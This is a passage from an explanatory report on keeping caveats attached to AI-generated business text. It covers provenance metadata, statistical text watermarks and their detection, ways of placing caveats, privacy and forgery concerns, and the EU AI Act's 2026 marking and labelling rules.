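The slide is worse for metadata than any file conversion, because the head of purchasing reads the email and types "Supplier: price fixed and delivery on track for 1 May". He doesn't copy any text, so no technical standard can attach the draft's history to his words. His presentation program could accurately record that he created the slide and when, but that record would make an AI system's forecast look like his own work.

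A screenshot contains only a picture of the text, so it loses any invisible characters and the addresses behind links. The phone may add its own metadata, but this describes the screenshot, not the draft. If the caveat is inside the frame, the next reader can still see it, so a screenshot can pass on a written caveat better than a retyped summary.

Provenance marks sent in a chat message can be lost when someone copies the content or when the chat service processes it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. That test measured what the platforms told people about a video, so it doesn't show whether a workplace chat service keeps invisible characters in pasted text. A company could find out in a few minutes by sending marked text through its own system and checking what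 arrives.

When someone asks a chatbot for a summary, it writes a new text. According to IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for news media, companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to keep an input's metadata marks "to the extent technically feasible" when their systems transform it. Pasted text may have no mark to keep, even where an uploaded file might.

Provenance metadata that survives into a summary could still mislead if it contained caveats. Suppose a document gives a fixed price and a delivery date, and its metadata includes the caveat "about 70%" for the date. If the summary kept the price and the metadata but left out the date, the caveat would seem to apply to the price. To prevent this, the summariser would have to update each caveat along with its claim, which requires understanding the text rather than just copying the metadata.

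### What a watermark adds

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words themselves, so it needs no hidden field. In one common method, a program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the model's vocabulary into a green half and a red half before the model chooses each token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens, which make up about half of any text without it.

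For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A higher z means the count is harder to explain by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would have at least that many green tokens less than once in 50,000 tries. With 13 green tokens out of 20, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.3, and unmarked text would have at least that many about 13% of the time.

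The EU's code requires a watermark only on free-form text of more than 200 tokens. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), the code's drafters considered that length enough for a basic level of reliability and expect the limit to fall as methods improve. The supplier draft that started the chain has about 35 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so it doesn't need a watermark. As free-form text it doesn't need signed metadata either, so it could reach the analyst without any machine-readable mark.

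On longer texts, a watermark has an advantage over metadata because it survives copying into an email, export to PDF and even a screenshot, as long as somebody converts the image back into text. It weakens as people or other models replace the original words, so it would not survive in the head of purchasing's slide.

A watermark indicates only that a certain AI system probably generated the text. It can't carry a likelihood or a source note. It can also remain detectable after a caveat is lost. If someone deletes "probably" from a 300-token draft, the count of green-list tokens hardly changes, and the detector will still report the watermark even though the text now presents delivery as certain.

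The people in the supplier example might not be able to run the detector anyway. Because watermarks in text are less reliable, the code allows providers to restrict the detection tool to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, a list that doesn't include purchasing departments. PLMJ, another law firm, notes that the code allows users to export a detection result with a signature, a hash and a timestamp, so an organization with access could at least file the result with the document.

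### Four places to put a caveat

The company could store the caveat in hidden metadata, print a visible label on the document, link to a stored original, or write the caveat into the same sentence as the claim.

| Design | If someone copies one sentence | If someone takes a screenshot | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden metadata | Usually lost | Lost | Software that displays it |
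| Label at the top | Lost | Kept if in the frame | Nothing |
| Link to the original | Lost unless it is in that sentence | Visible, but may not work | Access and time |
| Caveat in the sentence | Kept | Kept | Nothing |

Hidden metadata is the most convenient design for software, but it helps a hurried reader the least. It is still worth having for audits. If the supplier delivers late, an investigator could use the record to check which version contained the warning about the accounts and who received it.

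A visible label can show that an AI system wrote a document, but like a boilerplate disclaimer, it doesn't show which parts are uncertain. Readers who see "AI-generated" at the top of a board paper can't tell from it that the delivery date is much less certain than the price. The EU's code includes three standard icons, and according to Freshfields, user tests in several countries found that versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. A company that designs its own label should therefore use words, and could use more informative ones, such as "AI forecast, accounts not read".

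A link to the original can give readers access to every caveat while adding very little text. But readers have to follow it, and fewer than half did in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. The company also needs to store the draft somewhere that outlasts the analyst's chat history and let the people who will rely on it read it.

A caveat in the same sentence as the claim survives most ways of copying because people copy the two together. But anyone who rewrites the sentence can delete the caveat, and models often do.

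The designs fail in different ways, so combining two of them makes sense. Without buying new software, the analyst could write: "The supplier will probably (about 70%) deliver by 1 May; nobody has read its accounts (draft 214)." A colleague who copies the sentence also copies the caveats. If he rewrites it without them, he may still keep "draft 214", which the finance office can look up. A short number is better than a hyperlink because people can read and type it from a printout or a screenshot, where a link's address disappears.

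### Privacy, forgery and the appearance of proof

A detailed record can disclose things that its readers shouldn't know. If the finance office sends the board paper to the supplier by mistake, a hidden record could reveal that a customer had reported on the supplier's deliveries, and perhaps which customer, even if the visible text reveals little. The record could also show everyone in the company how often a particular analyst uses AI, which would give her a reason to paste only the text, without the record.

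WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization that works with video evidence, objected that the second draft of the EU's code acknowledged privacy concerns about some marking techniques but not about signed metadata, the most widely used way to comply. It did not think existing data protection law was enough. The final version, as quoted by IPTC, includes some protection. It encourages companies to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information" and to keep any such details separate from the AI mark. Source notes in a business are often sensitive, so following this advice would keep some of the best caveats out of the standard record. A reference number avoids this problem because it means nothing to a reader who can't open the archive.

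Nobody can alter a signed provenance record without breaking the signature, but anyone can remove the record entirely, and most texts never had one. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. An analyst can also retype an AI draft, save it as a new file and sign it as her own work, and the signature will be valid. Watermarks can lead to the opposite error, because someone could insert a false sentence into a long watermarked text and the detector would still attribute the whole text to the AI system.

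The more ordinary danger is that people take a valid signature as a sign that the content is true. A signature shows only that the holder of a key signed these words and that they have not changed since. Signing a forecast doesn't make it better calibrated, and if Deloitte had signed its report, the signature would have been valid despite the invented references.

A provenance label could make a caveat easier to lose. A manager who sees a green tick marked "Verified" beside a forecast may think somebody has checked the supplier, when a program has only checked a hash. Better wording would be "File unchanged since 14 April; claims not checked", which is less attractive on a screen but makes clear what the manager still has to find out.

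The cost of provenance metadata depends mainly on how many programs handle the document, because each one must support the standard. The company also needs a signing key and must protect it. Storing numbered drafts in a shared folder is cheaper, although someone still has to decide who can read them and how long to keep them.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking AI-generated text a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to add a machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organizations that use AI systems professionally, to visibly label some published text.

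The EU changed the deadlines shortly before the rules took effect, publishing an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers of newer systems had to comply from 2 August, when the labelling rule also took effect for deployers. Both rules now apply in full. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

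The code of practice, published on 10 June, is a voluntary way to comply. According to Morais Leitão's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument*, the European Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the board of national AI authorities agreed the next day. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a person checking a text doesn't have to try each provider's tool. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that their own methods are good enough.

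The marks that the law requires contain very little. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers need not keep a full history of a text's origin and changes. The marks should show how the content was produced, not who created it, so providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects the analyst's privacy, but a legally sufficient mark would not identify her to the finance office. The marking rule also does not require a likelihood, a source note or any other caveat.

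### How far the rules reach inside an organization

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They do give examples close to ordinary office work.

| Text | Machine-readable mark from the provider | Visible label from the organization |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary for colleagues | Yes, with a narrow exemption | No |
| AI transcript or translation for colleagues | No | No |
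| Message between AI agents that no person sees | No | No |
| AI-written investor report on a listed company's website | Yes | Yes, unless people have properly reviewed it |

Summaries need a mark because the Commission counts them, like paraphrases, as changing a text's meaning. It treats transcripts and translations as minor alterations. That is an understandable way to limit the burden on providers, but a transcript or translation can also change what a sentence means, as the AI transcript in *U.S. v. Smith* did.

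An organization must meet three conditions to qualify for the exemption for internal business systems. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. It must be intended only for a limited group of people, chosen in advance, who work for the provider or the deployer. It must also not be intended for outsiders, and there must be safeguards against leaks. A delivery forecast for the board is probably not technical enough. The exemption also excludes AI systems that are open to the public, so the maker of an ordinary chatbot must still mark its output even when a customer uses it for internal notes.

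A manufacturer that builds its own chatbot counts as both its provider and its deployer, even if only its employees use it. The manufacturer would then itself have to mark the chatbot's output unless it met all three conditions.

The duty to add a visible label is much narrower, covering only text that an organization publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission says that professional correspondence and text on an internal company network do not count as published. It also lists a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client on legal compliance among the examples the rule does not cover. The analyst's email, the slide and the board paper therefore need no label, however much of them an AI system wrote.

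Even published text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Commission's standard, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting spelling or giving quick approval doesn't count, and neither would checking footnote links, as the Australian department did with Deloitte's report.

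Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a particular text met that standard. Freshfields notes that organizations following the code must name who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organize reviews, but need not record each review. A reader of an unlabelled report then has the same problem as the caseworkers at the Norwegian financial institution.

Under the guidelines, if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies and the text counts as AI-generated again. A similar rule would be useful inside a company. A manager's approval of the analyst's email would cover the email but not the two-line version that a chatbot later made from it, and the "Reviewed by" field in the record would go back to "Nobody yet" whenever the wording changed.
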